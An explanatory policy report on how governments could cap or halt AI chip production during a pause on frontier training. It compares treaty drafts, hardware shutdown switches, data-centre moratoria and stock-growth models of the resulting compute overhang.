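# Limiting AI Chip Production and Hardware Progress During a Pause on Frontier AI Training

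## How AI chips are made and why they would pile up during a training pause

Companies build the most powerful AI models on accelerators, processors designed for the arithmetic of AI that go mainly to data centres. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A training pause is a halt, by law or agreement, to training above a set size or capability, while existing models may stay in use. No government has imposed one, but drafts exist. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that works on extinction risk from AI. It measures a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. It would prohibit runs above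 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave existing chips and models in service.

A ban on frontier training restricts how people use AI chips, but factories could keep making them unless another rule stopped them. Developers could not use the added computing power for frontier training during the pause, but they could use it as soon as the pause ended. People in the field call this accumulated computing power an overhang. Advocates of a pause worry that developers could then put years' worth of it into a single training run and jump several model generations at once. Safety researchers would have no chance to study the models in between, where they would hope to find warning signs.

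A large stock of chips is also dangerous during the pause. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that left their proposed agreement with its chips intact might build a prohibited system quickly, leaving others little time to react. If governments had decommissioned the chips and the factories, it might need a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter breakout time (the time a defector needs to reach a prohibited capability) so that people can keep using existing AI, and they rely on verification and enforcement to manage the risk.

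### From design to data centre

An accelerator starts as a design, and the largest designer is Nvidia. Its engineers specify what the chip must do, turn that into a detailed model of the circuit logic, and use specialised software to convert the model into a physical layout. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Some designers share the work with other firms. Google sets the architecture of its accelerator, the TPU, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Amazon's own Annapurna Labs designs its Trainium chip with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip.

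Engineers draw each chip layout for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as "5-nanometre". Newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area. Each manufacturer supplies a kit of rules and data for its own process, so engineers cannot easily move a finished design from one factory to another.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, owns the factories, or fabs, that make nearly all leading accelerators. Production starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etch the pattern into the material underneath. They repeat this with different materials and patterns, through hundreds of steps, until the transistors and the wiring above them are complete. The newest manufacturing processes need extreme ultraviolet light, from machines that only the Dutch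 firm ASML makes. One finished wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies, the small rectangles that hold the circuits.

This kind of die is useless without fast memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), by stacking memory chips on top of one another. The stacks must be ready before the next step, advanced packaging, in which TSMC joins the processor and memory in one unit using a process called CoWoS. Packaging is less complex than wafer fabrication, but it is still required, and packaging plants are not always near the fab. TSMC now makes dies for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in Arizona, but Tom's Hardware reported that all of them still cross the Pacific for packaging.

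Most accelerators then go into servers. Nvidia sells some complete servers, while companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell many of the rest. The most common Blackwell system is a rack of 72 accelerators. The buyers are mostly large technology and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave. They install the racks in data centres and often rent the computing power to AI developers.

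Making an AI chip and putting it to work in a data centre takes perhaps six to ten months. Fabricating the wafer is usually estimated to take three to four months for the newest nodes. Epoch AI assumes that the accelerator ships about 10 weeks after the finished logic wafer leaves the fab, with a range of 8 to 14. Testing and cutting the wafer take one to four of those weeks, and packaging, final assembly and further tests take about eight. These figures are rough, and a separate Epoch AI analysis places production of the logic die 16 weeks before shipment. Installation then adds more time. In May 2025 CoreWeave reported a gap of about three months between delivery and paid use, and by the end of that year it reported a gap of only weeks. The time from finished wafer to working chip is therefore roughly three to six months. Accelerators already in production when a pause began would keep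 arriving in data centres for at least half a year.

### Stock, output and the H100-equivalent

The chip stock is the computing capacity of all working accelerators at a given time. Chip output is the capacity made each year. Next year's stock is this year's stock plus output, minus the capacity that fails or goes out of service.

If a rule merely froze AI chip output at its current level, the stock of chips in use could still grow for years. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an accelerator at three to six years. If factories make a constant amount each year and every chip lasts five years, the stock grows until it equals five years' output, then levels off. A stock that started at two years' output would grow to 2.5 times its initial size. Output has actually been rising, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024 on Epoch AI's count.

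Sales figures also overstate how much AI computing capacity is running, because chips take time to install. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) imply that between a fifth and two-fifths of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running, depending on whether the lag between sale and operation was one quarter or two.

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, an accelerator that began shipping in late 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips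 that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, the method uses 16-bit figures instead.

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic but not memory or software. Epoch AI regards the conversion as most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Inference often depends more on how fast a chip can move data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity. A limit in H100-equivalents would therefore track the training overhang fairly well but the use of existing models rather badly.

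### Why a ban on training would not stop the orders

Inference needs accelerators too, and the main proposals allow it to continue. Barnett (2026) builds on the agreement by Scher and colleagues in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The proposal would permit inference on existing systems on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. How much of the world's AI computing goes to inference is uncertain. Deloitte expected inference to account for roughly two-thirds in 2026, up from half in 2025, while McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* projects that it will overtake training only by 2030. How far chip orders might drop when training stopped depends partly on which forecast is right, but orders would not vanish under either.

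The rest is not all frontier training either. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that developers use most of their research computing for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A rule against very large runs would leave much of that demand in place unless it also restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. Recommender systems, smaller developers, image and video generation, biology and robotics all use some of the remainder.

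If a pause freed chips from training, there would be demand for them elsewhere, at least at first. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites evidence of a shortage, including tighter usage limits on Anthropic's Claude at peak hours and H100 rental prices higher than they were several years earlier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

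Existing commitments would also give chipmakers a reason to keep producing during a pause. According to CNAS, customers had booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028 by the spring of 2026, and had reserved all the capacity of a planned fab in Arizona before construction began. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a financing partnership meant to bring OpenAI and Anthropic more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure by the end of 2028. If a pause began tomorrow, these commitments would already be in place and several fabs would be half built. The owners of a fab have already paid for most of it, so they would want to run it.

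Buyers might also keep buying chips because they expect the pause to end. At the end of 2025 Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200 accelerators, which Epoch AI thinks it meant to sell in China once the United States approved the exports. This is a small precedent for a firm building stock for a legally closed market that it expects to reopen. But in March 2026, with those sales still stalled, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to its next generation, for which American firms had confirmed orders. Barnett warns that governments that expect a prohibition may also stockpile computing power beforehand, to keep some of it outside the monitoring.

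Holding idle chips for years would still be a poor investment. Accelerators have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so a buyer who waited three years would get roughly 2.2 times as much computing for the same money. Hoarding chips purely on speculation makes sense only near the expected end of a pause. The overhang is more likely to consist of chips that owners use for paid inference during the pause and switch to training when the law allows. Deloitte expects most AI computation to stay on expensive general-purpose accelerators, with chips optimised for inference a smaller market, so much of the fleet could be used for training.

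A pause alone might achieve much of what a cap on chip production would. Spending on AI chips and data centres was heading for about $1 trillion a year in 2026 and took up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies. Some of that spending is a bet on better models, which a pause would prevent. Chipmakers are already nervous. TSMC's chief executive has said that misjudging AI demand would be a disaster for the company, and the memory makers cut investment after losing money in 2023. Orders could well fall, but the stock of chips would stop growing only if they fell to the level needed to replace worn-out chips. That seems unlikely in the first years, because customers are queuing for inference.

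### Quantity, performance and capacity

A government that wanted to keep the overhang small could limit the number of AI chips made, the performance of each chip, or the industry's capacity to make more. These limits would have different effects, because computing power has grown through both more chips and better ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) assembled data on about 500 systems and found that the performance of the leading ones grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips in these leading systems and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year.

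A limit only on the number of chips would therefore still let the computing power produced each year grow. If factories made the same number of accelerators every year and each year's chips were 1.6 times as fast as the last, annual output of computing power would be about ten times higher after five years. The 1.6 rate applies to chips in the largest systems. AI chips in general have improved more slowly, by about 1.4 times a year in 16-bit arithmetic, which would still mean a fivefold rise. Between the second and third quarters of 2026 alone, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65 per cent in units but doubled in computing power, on Epoch AI's figures, because the mix shifted to stronger chips.

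If a rule limits chip performance instead, for example by freezing process nodes or capping memory, developers can compensate by buying more chips, though this takes more electricity, floor space and networking. A production cap measured in H100-equivalents covers both more chips and faster chips, because it multiplies the number of chips by their performance, but the unit doesn't account for memory.

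A ban on expanding chipmaking capacity (fabs, clean rooms, lithography machines and packaging lines) would take effect slowly, because manufacturers could get more out of existing lines and AI firms could take over capacity used for other products. TSMC has run its 3-nanometre lines near or above their planned maximum since late 2025, partly by putting off maintenance, and AI firms spent years outbidding smartphone makers for space in the same fabs. The length of the delay would depend on which capacity was frozen. In 2025 the four largest accelerator designers used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic wafers, by Epoch AI's estimate, but over 90 per cent of its CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A freeze on logic fabs alone would have left them plenty of room to grow at the expense of phones and laptops, while a freeze on packaging or memory would have constrained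 them almost immediately. A capacity freeze would also keep limiting production after it ended, because new fabs would take another two to four years to build, whereas firms could restart idle lines if governments lifted a cap on the number of chips produced.

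## The proposals and what each would limit

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits training, and it also has an article on chip production that deals mostly with tracking. Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory through packaging and sale, until its owner installed it in a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until the treaty's technical body approved a way to track them.

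The production cap appears only in the article's seventh and last paragraph. It would let an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications", but not for stockpiling. The draft gives no figure and does not require the Council to set a cap. Without one, plants that accepted monitoring could make as many chips as they could sell. "Modest" could also cover a wide range of growth rates. After ten years, a chip stock would be about 1.6 times as large if it grew by 5 per cent a year, and about six times as large if it grew by 20 per cent. The difference matters because the agreement might last for decades.

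The draft has only two founding members, so both would presumably have to agree to a cap. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of 15 states that took most decisions by majority, so the other members could have outvoted the United States or China. The later draft reflects the actual distribution of power more closely, but it makes a cap easier to block.

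Paragraph 7 aims to stop a member from building up so much production capacity that it could leave the agreement and race to superintelligence. A cap on annual output would achieve that only indirectly, since an idle fab keeps its capacity. The draft's trade rules are more direct. They presume approval for sales of AI chips between member states but require the Council's consensus for sales of chipmaking equipment. States outside the agreement could normally buy neither. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because chips last only a few years, while a fab can keep producing them for much longer.

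A separate article would restrict research on better chip fabrication and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. The draft addresses both sources of growth in computing power, more chips and better chips, but leaves only the cap on numbers to the Council's discretion. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, which would close a loophole in any replacement quota.

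The agreement has no fixed term, and Scher and colleagues think five years may be too short. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, has had several years of success and experts agree that its methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously from then on.

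### Why the treaty draft keeps fabs open

Scher and colleagues accept a shorter breakout time so that people can keep using AI, and also see continued production as a reason for countries to join. A country inside the agreement could own and make AI chips under supervision, while members would try to stop outsiders from getting them. This resembles the bargain in nuclear non-proliferation, where states accept inspections and may keep civilian nuclear programmes.

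The argument depends on inspectors being able to track new chips and prevent smuggling. If they could not do both, the fallback that Scher and colleagues describe is a ban on all new AI chips. A ban would still require some inspection to confirm that the affected plants had closed or were making only other products. The rule is stricter for chips already in data centres, where owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not determine.

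It also depends on existing models being safe to run. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much through inference alone. They added that if a model could automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Models have improved a great deal since then, so negotiators today would need to re-examine that judgment before agreeing to leave the chips running and let factories replace them.

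### Halting or dismantling production

Some advocates of a pause would stop all production and sale of new data-centre accelerators but let existing chips keep running. Governments would enforce the halt through export controls on EUV lithography machines and through agreements with the companies that run the fabs.

Advocates of a production halt point out that algorithms and finished models spread quickly. Openly released models trail the best closed ones by months, so safety rules at a few leading companies would soon fail to cover much of the danger. But everyone who trains a large model needs chips, and the leading-edge factories that make them are few and hard to hide, more so than data centres. Advocates also argue that governments could let production restart in steps, to control how quickly computing power grew after the halt.

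They are less clear about when production should restart and what should stop. A halt on only the accelerators bound for training clusters would be very hard to apply, because buyers can also use most of these chips for inference, and a manufacturer can't know what buyers will do with them a year later. In practice, the halt would have to cover nearly all accelerators. That would be stricter than a replacement quota, because failed chips would not be replaced. Much of today's fleet would fail during a long pause, and the AI services that run on it would have to shrink too.

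An even stricter proposal would dismantle the supply chain, including chips and factories. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people who handed in unregistered chips, perhaps well above the market price. An international agreement would let countries check on one another. Governments might then do some monitoring of people with rare chipmaking skills, in case they restarted production in secret.

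Supporters of closing leading fabs present it as a way to avoid mass surveillance. If dangerous AI becomes cheap to build, they expect governments to start watching what everyone does with a computer, and they would rather remove the hardware while it is still concentrated in a few places. They think consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops have not changed much in a decade. That is optimistic, because leading fabs also make processors for these devices. Closing the fabs would affect them directly, even if older designs remained good enough for most people.

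Dismantling would leave almost no overhang of chips and a very long breakout time. It would also end most uses of AI that Scher and colleagues want to preserve, and would be the hardest of these measures to reverse if the fears behind it proved wrong.

### A switch for the world's computing power

Other plans would control chips after they leave the factory. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants governments to be able to cut the computing power available worldwide by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. They would do this only at a critical moment, for example if a nearly superintelligent system began to do things that risked catastrophe. Until then, developers could carry on much as before.

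Buterin's method would put a small trusted chip inside industrial AI hardware. Each week the hardware would need signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, or it would stop working. The same signatures would serve every device, so the three bodies could not keep a favoured company's machines running while shutting down everyone else's. Consumer computers would be exempt, which is one reason Buterin aims to cut 90 to 99 per cent of available computing power rather than all of it.

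Buterin would try legal liability for AI harms first and turn to the switch only if liability seemed too weak. The switch is appealing partly because it does not depend on a forecast of how AI will develop. Rules based on the cost of a training run can quickly become outdated, as cheaper training and the growing use of computing power for inference have shown. Buterin also thinks that a year of treating the problem as an emergency could be worth a century of complacent work.

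Even these large cuts would undo only a few years of growth. At the recent rate of about 2.6-fold a year, a 90 per cent cut would take the world back about two and a half years, and a 99 per cent cut nearly five.

The switch would also take time to reach most chips, because those already in service would not have the lock unless someone retrofitted them. If every new accelerator had it from tomorrow and the stock kept growing at that rate, unlocked chips would still make up a tenth of the total after about two and a half years, or somewhat less as old ones failed. A production cap would slow the fall in their share, because fewer locked chips would join the stock. Scher and colleagues reject the underlying reasoning because they think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They would therefore track down existing chips as well.

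The all-or-nothing design creates a problem for limiting the overhang, because when the signatures resumed, every accelerator would become usable at once, including any made during the shutdown. Few customers would pay for machines they could not turn on, so orders might collapse even without a cap on production. But if the shutdown had a known end date one or two years after it began, some customers would have a reason to buy shortly before that date.

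*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) combines controls inside the hardware with limits on production. Its "Compute Pause Button" would temporarily prevent training above a set number of FLOP. The paper mentions 10²⁵ as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often use, which is ten times the limit in the treaty draft. An expert panel would revise the number as algorithms improved. Governments would set production quotas and export controls in advance to determine how much computing power reached the market and who could buy it. An international body, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would oversee the supply chain.

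Besides quotas, this design includes offline licensing, under which an accelerator would perform a fixed amount of computation and then stop until a regulator renewed its licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues think that manufacturers could deliver a version through software updates within a year, although a well-resourced owner might defeat it. Tamper-resistant hardware would take several years. Al Ramiah and colleagues are wary of limiting the connections between chips to prevent large training runs, because researchers at Google DeepMind have shown that training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need. This weakness makes quotas more useful, because they limit the total computing power that anyone could assemble from scattered machines.

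### More chips under joint supervision

*AI 2040* takes nearly the opposite approach to production. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026. The new scenario recommends a course called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blog post *total research transparency would be nice* summarises the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries regulate frontier development together, so that neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners.

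Plan A does not depend on keeping chips scarce. Readers who discussed the AI Futures Project's announcement describe a large build-out of data centres. The agreement would hold back improvements in algorithms, and most of the remaining AI progress would come from computing power. Governments could see how developers used that computing power. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan would also put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, deliberately vulnerable to attack, so that each side could destroy the other's computing power if the deal broke down. Friedman objects that vulnerable assets can tempt a government to strike first or to seize them during a false alarm, and that Canada and Mongolia might object to the arrangement.

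The only production limit attached to Plan A concerns consumer chips. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a government that wanted to train a prohibited model on ordinary computers would need perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's supply, which it could not gather secretly. If an economic boom greatly increased production, the same amount of hardware might become easier to hide. If consumer hardware output looks likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A suggests a tradable cap, a redesign that makes the chips unsuitable for AI training, or both.

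The discussion of the announcement also produced a variant much closer to a production cap, which a commenter called Plan A*. It would let work on algorithms continue but restrict the supply of computing power so heavily that progress would slow anyway. The commenter thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The main disagreement is over how far new algorithms depend on large experiments. Another commenter estimated that around 90 per cent of them do, in which case a chip cap would slow both hardware and software. A third expected someone to find a method so efficient that modest hardware would be enough, which would make a cap on data-centre chips much less useful. None of them offered strong evidence. Restricting both chips and research, as Scher and colleagues do, is more cautious but requires much broader controls.

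How Plan A would end is less clear, since 2040 is a date in a scenario, not when the plan would expire. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for giving a lot of detail on making computing power visible to governments but no procedure for deciding what to do with that information. The AI Futures Project also describes a longer halt, Plan S, which one participant in the discussion took to mean a delay of more than 25 years. A member of the project wrote in the same discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

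### A ban on new data centres

The proposal with the most support among elected politicians is a halt to data-centre construction, and it does not mention chip factories. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a national halt in December 2025 and was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). Asianet Newsable reported Buterin's reply that governments should build a pause button instead of slowing AI immediately. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate.

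The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware, whatever its stated purpose. The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains, and prevent new data centres from raising household electricity bills or worsening climate change. Because these conditions are so broad, the halt could last for many years.

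The moratorium would not pause training, since frontier training could continue in existing data centres, but it could still have a large effect on chips. The bill counts server racks as part of a data centre but does not define "upgrading". On a strict reading, owners could not replace old accelerators with faster ones, and American demand would shrink to repairs at most. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. The ban includes re-exports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, so as written it could cover American-designed accelerators made in Taiwan. Chipmakers would lose much of their market, but the bill would not limit what they produce. They could still stockpile chips to sell once Congress lifted the moratorium, though they would not know when that would happen.

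The bill's findings cite warnings about human extinction and calls for a pause, but much of its political support comes from other concerns. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) describes a press conference in November, after the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, at which lawmakers spoke about electricity prices, pollution and strain on the grid. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that Hawley, a Republican senator, called for a moratorium the same month. The Trump administration wants more data centres. Even if the bill passed, a coalition united partly by concern over power bills might accept a law that addressed those bills and left the growth of AI computing alone.

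### The proposals compared

All of these plans do more than track chips, but the production rules in the treaty draft would do little more than that unless the Council set a cap.

| Proposal | Limit on chip output | Limit on use | Tracking | Duration and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Optional cap: replacement plus "modest expansion"; none from unmonitored plants | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | All new chips and all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Possibly decades, until governments judge development safe |
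| Halt on new accelerators | Zero for data centres | None on existing chips | Mainly fabs and their equipment | Criteria unsettled; restart in steps |
| Dismantling the supply chain | Zero, with fabs closed | Owners give up their chips | Search for remaining chips | No end date |
| Buterin | None | Cut of 90 to 99 per cent in available computing power | Possibly registration and location checks | One to two years, in an emergency |
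| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Production quotas | No training above an adjustable FLOP ceiling | Registry of chips, with checks on buyers | Temporary |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | None on AI chips; possible cap on consumer chips | Joint US–Chinese regulation of frontier AI | Computing power visible to governments | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 |
| U.S. Senate bill | None directly; lower demand | No new or upgraded US data centres | Quarterly reports on data centres | Until Congress passes the required laws |

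## How large a stockpile a pause would leave

### Stock and output in 2026

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips with the computing capacity of about 20 million H100s. Between 12 and 16 million of these H100-equivalents were running. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during the year, so chip designers must have sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025.

These are estimates, because the companies rarely say how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, which accounts for over 60 per cent of the total, Epoch AI divides the company's AI hardware revenue by the estimated average price of each chip model. Nvidia's chief executive later provided a partial check on the results. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and its close relatives) and three million of its successor, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch's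 estimates were 4.3 million and about 2.5 million. For Google's chips, Epoch starts from Broadcom's earnings and an estimate of production costs, and for Huawei's it relies on analysts' counts.

In most of the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The figures for Amazon's chips are the least certain. The dataset leaves out several smaller designers, which would probably add less than 10 per cent to the total, and does not subtract chips that have gone out of service.

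For a forecast, the growth rate matters more than the level. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found that they grew 3.3 times a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes the rush for H100s in 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. Since 2024, they have grown about 2.5 times a year. The chip-by-chip estimates behind the trend total about 0.9 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024 and 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, which is growth of 2.6 times a year. Growth may have slowed a little further since then, but Epoch AI could not rule out that the apparent slowdown was due to chance or a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

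If growth is 2.5 times a year, companies would sell a little over 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the total would reach about 50 million by the end of the year. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large data centres held about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed capacity. That implies about 44 million worldwide, while the sales trend gives little more than 30 million for the same month. Some of the sites were still under construction, which may explain part of the gap. Fifty million is a reasonable starting estimate, but it could easily be off by ten million.

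### What limits output now

In 2024 and 2025, electricity for data centres was usually what limited new AI computing. By May 2026, when CNAS published its paper on the shortage, the limit was the supply of chips, and the scarcest inputs were logic wafers and memory. TSMC's chief executive had said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce, and TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. The packaging bottleneck of 2023 was easing, but a shortage of packaging still led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

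The shortage goes back to 2023 and 2024, when TSMC and the memory makers invested less than they had in 2022. TSMC did not expect supply to meet demand before 2027, and the head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

Output has still kept growing fast. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. At that rate it would ship about 3.2 million TPUs a year, slightly more than the three million in the analysts' reduced forecast.

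It is less certain that output can grow 2.5 times a year until 2029. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* allows for a slowdown and projects that AI data-centre capacity will rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 by 2031. EUV machines would not limit this growth, since by then they could in theory support more than twice as much capacity. In the forecast, power capacity grows about 1.65 times a year. If chips also kept doing about a third more work per watt each year, as the leading systems have, computing capacity would grow about 2.2 times a year. A rate of 2.25 is therefore a sensible slow case.

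### Three years with and without a cap

A one-line model is enough to compare the options:

next year's stock = (1 − d) × this year's stock + output

Here d is the share of chips that fail or go out of service each year. If the stock is 1 when a three-year pause begins and keeps growing by a factor of 2.25 each year, it ends at 2.25³, or about 11.4.

A freeze would hold chip output at its level in the year before the pause. If the stock grew 2.25-fold that year to reach 1, it started at about 0.44, so factories added about 0.56. Three more years at that rate, with no failures, would bring the stock to about 2.7. A replacement quota would keep it at 1. If factories made nothing and 10 per cent of the chips failed each year, about 0.73 (0.9³) would be left after three years.

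At the current growth rate of 2.5 times a year, the stock would reach 15.6 times its starting size without a cap and 2.8 times with the freeze. The uncapped result is very sensitive to the growth rate because the model cubes that rate. If sales returned to the 3.3-fold trend, the uncapped stock would reach 36 times its starting size.

The effect of a freeze depends on which baseline period governments choose. Because output rises throughout the year, production in the last quarter runs over a third above the year's average. A freeze at that pace would let the stock grow to about 3.5 times its starting size. A quota that only let factories replace retired chips would be much tighter than a freeze at either rate. If 10 per cent of the stock were retired each year and the stock had been growing 2.5-fold annually, factories could make only a sixth of what they had made the year before.

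### How long the chips would last

The 10 per cent figure is an assumption. Epoch AI does not model failures, and its range for a chip's working life, three to six years, is wide enough to change how many chips would remain. When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, 60 per cent of the chips are less than a year old. If production stopped and every chip failed at exactly five years old, 84 per cent would still be running after three years. With a four-year life, 60 per cent would still be running, and with a three-year life, none would.

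The short lives are unlikely in a pause. Owners often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity and floor space, and they would have less reason to do so if they could not buy replacements. This is already happening on a small scale. CNAS reports that Meta is extending the planned life of some older data centres because it cannot get new servers fast enough. A tight cap would therefore lower d, and a regulator who set a replacement quota from pre-pause retirement rates would allow too many new chips.

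At the end of 2025, chips that had been sold but were not yet running would have added between a quarter and two-thirds to the working stock as owners installed them. If production stopped completely, working capacity would therefore rise for several months before it began to fall. If the backlog were at the upper end of that range and 10 per cent of chips failed each year, the world would still have more working AI capacity three years after production stopped than on the day it stopped.

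### The largest training run on the day the pause ends

The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. The *Compute Forecast* supplement to the AI 2027 scenario gives a marketed rating for the H100 that corresponds to about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. A chip that achieves a third of this for 100 days performs about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

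Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million. This was roughly a tenth of the capacity then running worldwide. The table assumes that a leading developer still has a tenth of the world's stock when the pause ends and uses all of it for one 100-day training run.

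| Rule during a three-year pause | Stock at 2.25× growth | Stock at 2.5× growth | H100-equivalents, starting from 50 million (2.5×) | Largest run (2.5×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on output | 11.4 | 15.6 | 780 million | 4.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Output frozen at last year's level, no failures | 2.7 | 2.8 | 140 million | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Replacement quota | 1 | 1 | 50 million | 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
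| No output, 10 per cent fail each year | 0.73 | 0.73 | 36 million | 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The absolute numbers are rough, because a developer might train for six months or achieve a higher share of peak speed. The ratios between the rows are more reliable.

Before any pause, the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the 15.6-fold jump after an uncapped pause equals a little under two years of growth, and the 2.8-fold jump after a freeze equals about eight months. Three years without a pause would have multiplied the largest runs by 64 to 125 if the trend had held. So even an uncapped pause would leave training runs smaller than if there had been no pause, although the increase would come all at once. Frontier runs have grown faster than the total stock of computing power partly because leading developers have been taking a larger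 share of it, and Epoch AI expects that share to stop rising within a few years. After that, an uncapped three-year pause would store up nearly three years' growth in training runs.

A production cap would not stop a developer from gaining a larger share of the world's chips. If its share rose from a tenth to half, its largest possible training run would grow fivefold under any of these rules, including a replacement quota. To prevent this, governments would also have to limit who could buy or rent existing chips.

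Location is a weaker constraint. According to Epoch AI, the largest single data centre had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months. One site in Memphis is planned to reach about 1.4 million. The developer's share under a replacement quota, five million H100-equivalents, would fill three or four sites of that size. The developer would have to link them for a single run, but training across distant sites needs much less bandwidth than it used to.

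### Would companies keep ordering chips?

The uncapped rows assume that investment continues as it would without a pause, but a pause might well reduce it. If spending on chips stopped growing when the pause began, output would still rise because chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, and the stock would reach about 4.1 after three years instead of 15.6. If spending fell by half and stayed there, the stock would still reach about 2.6, nearly as much as under a freeze. With 10 per cent of the stock failing each year, spending would have to fall by about nine-tenths to keep the stock constant.

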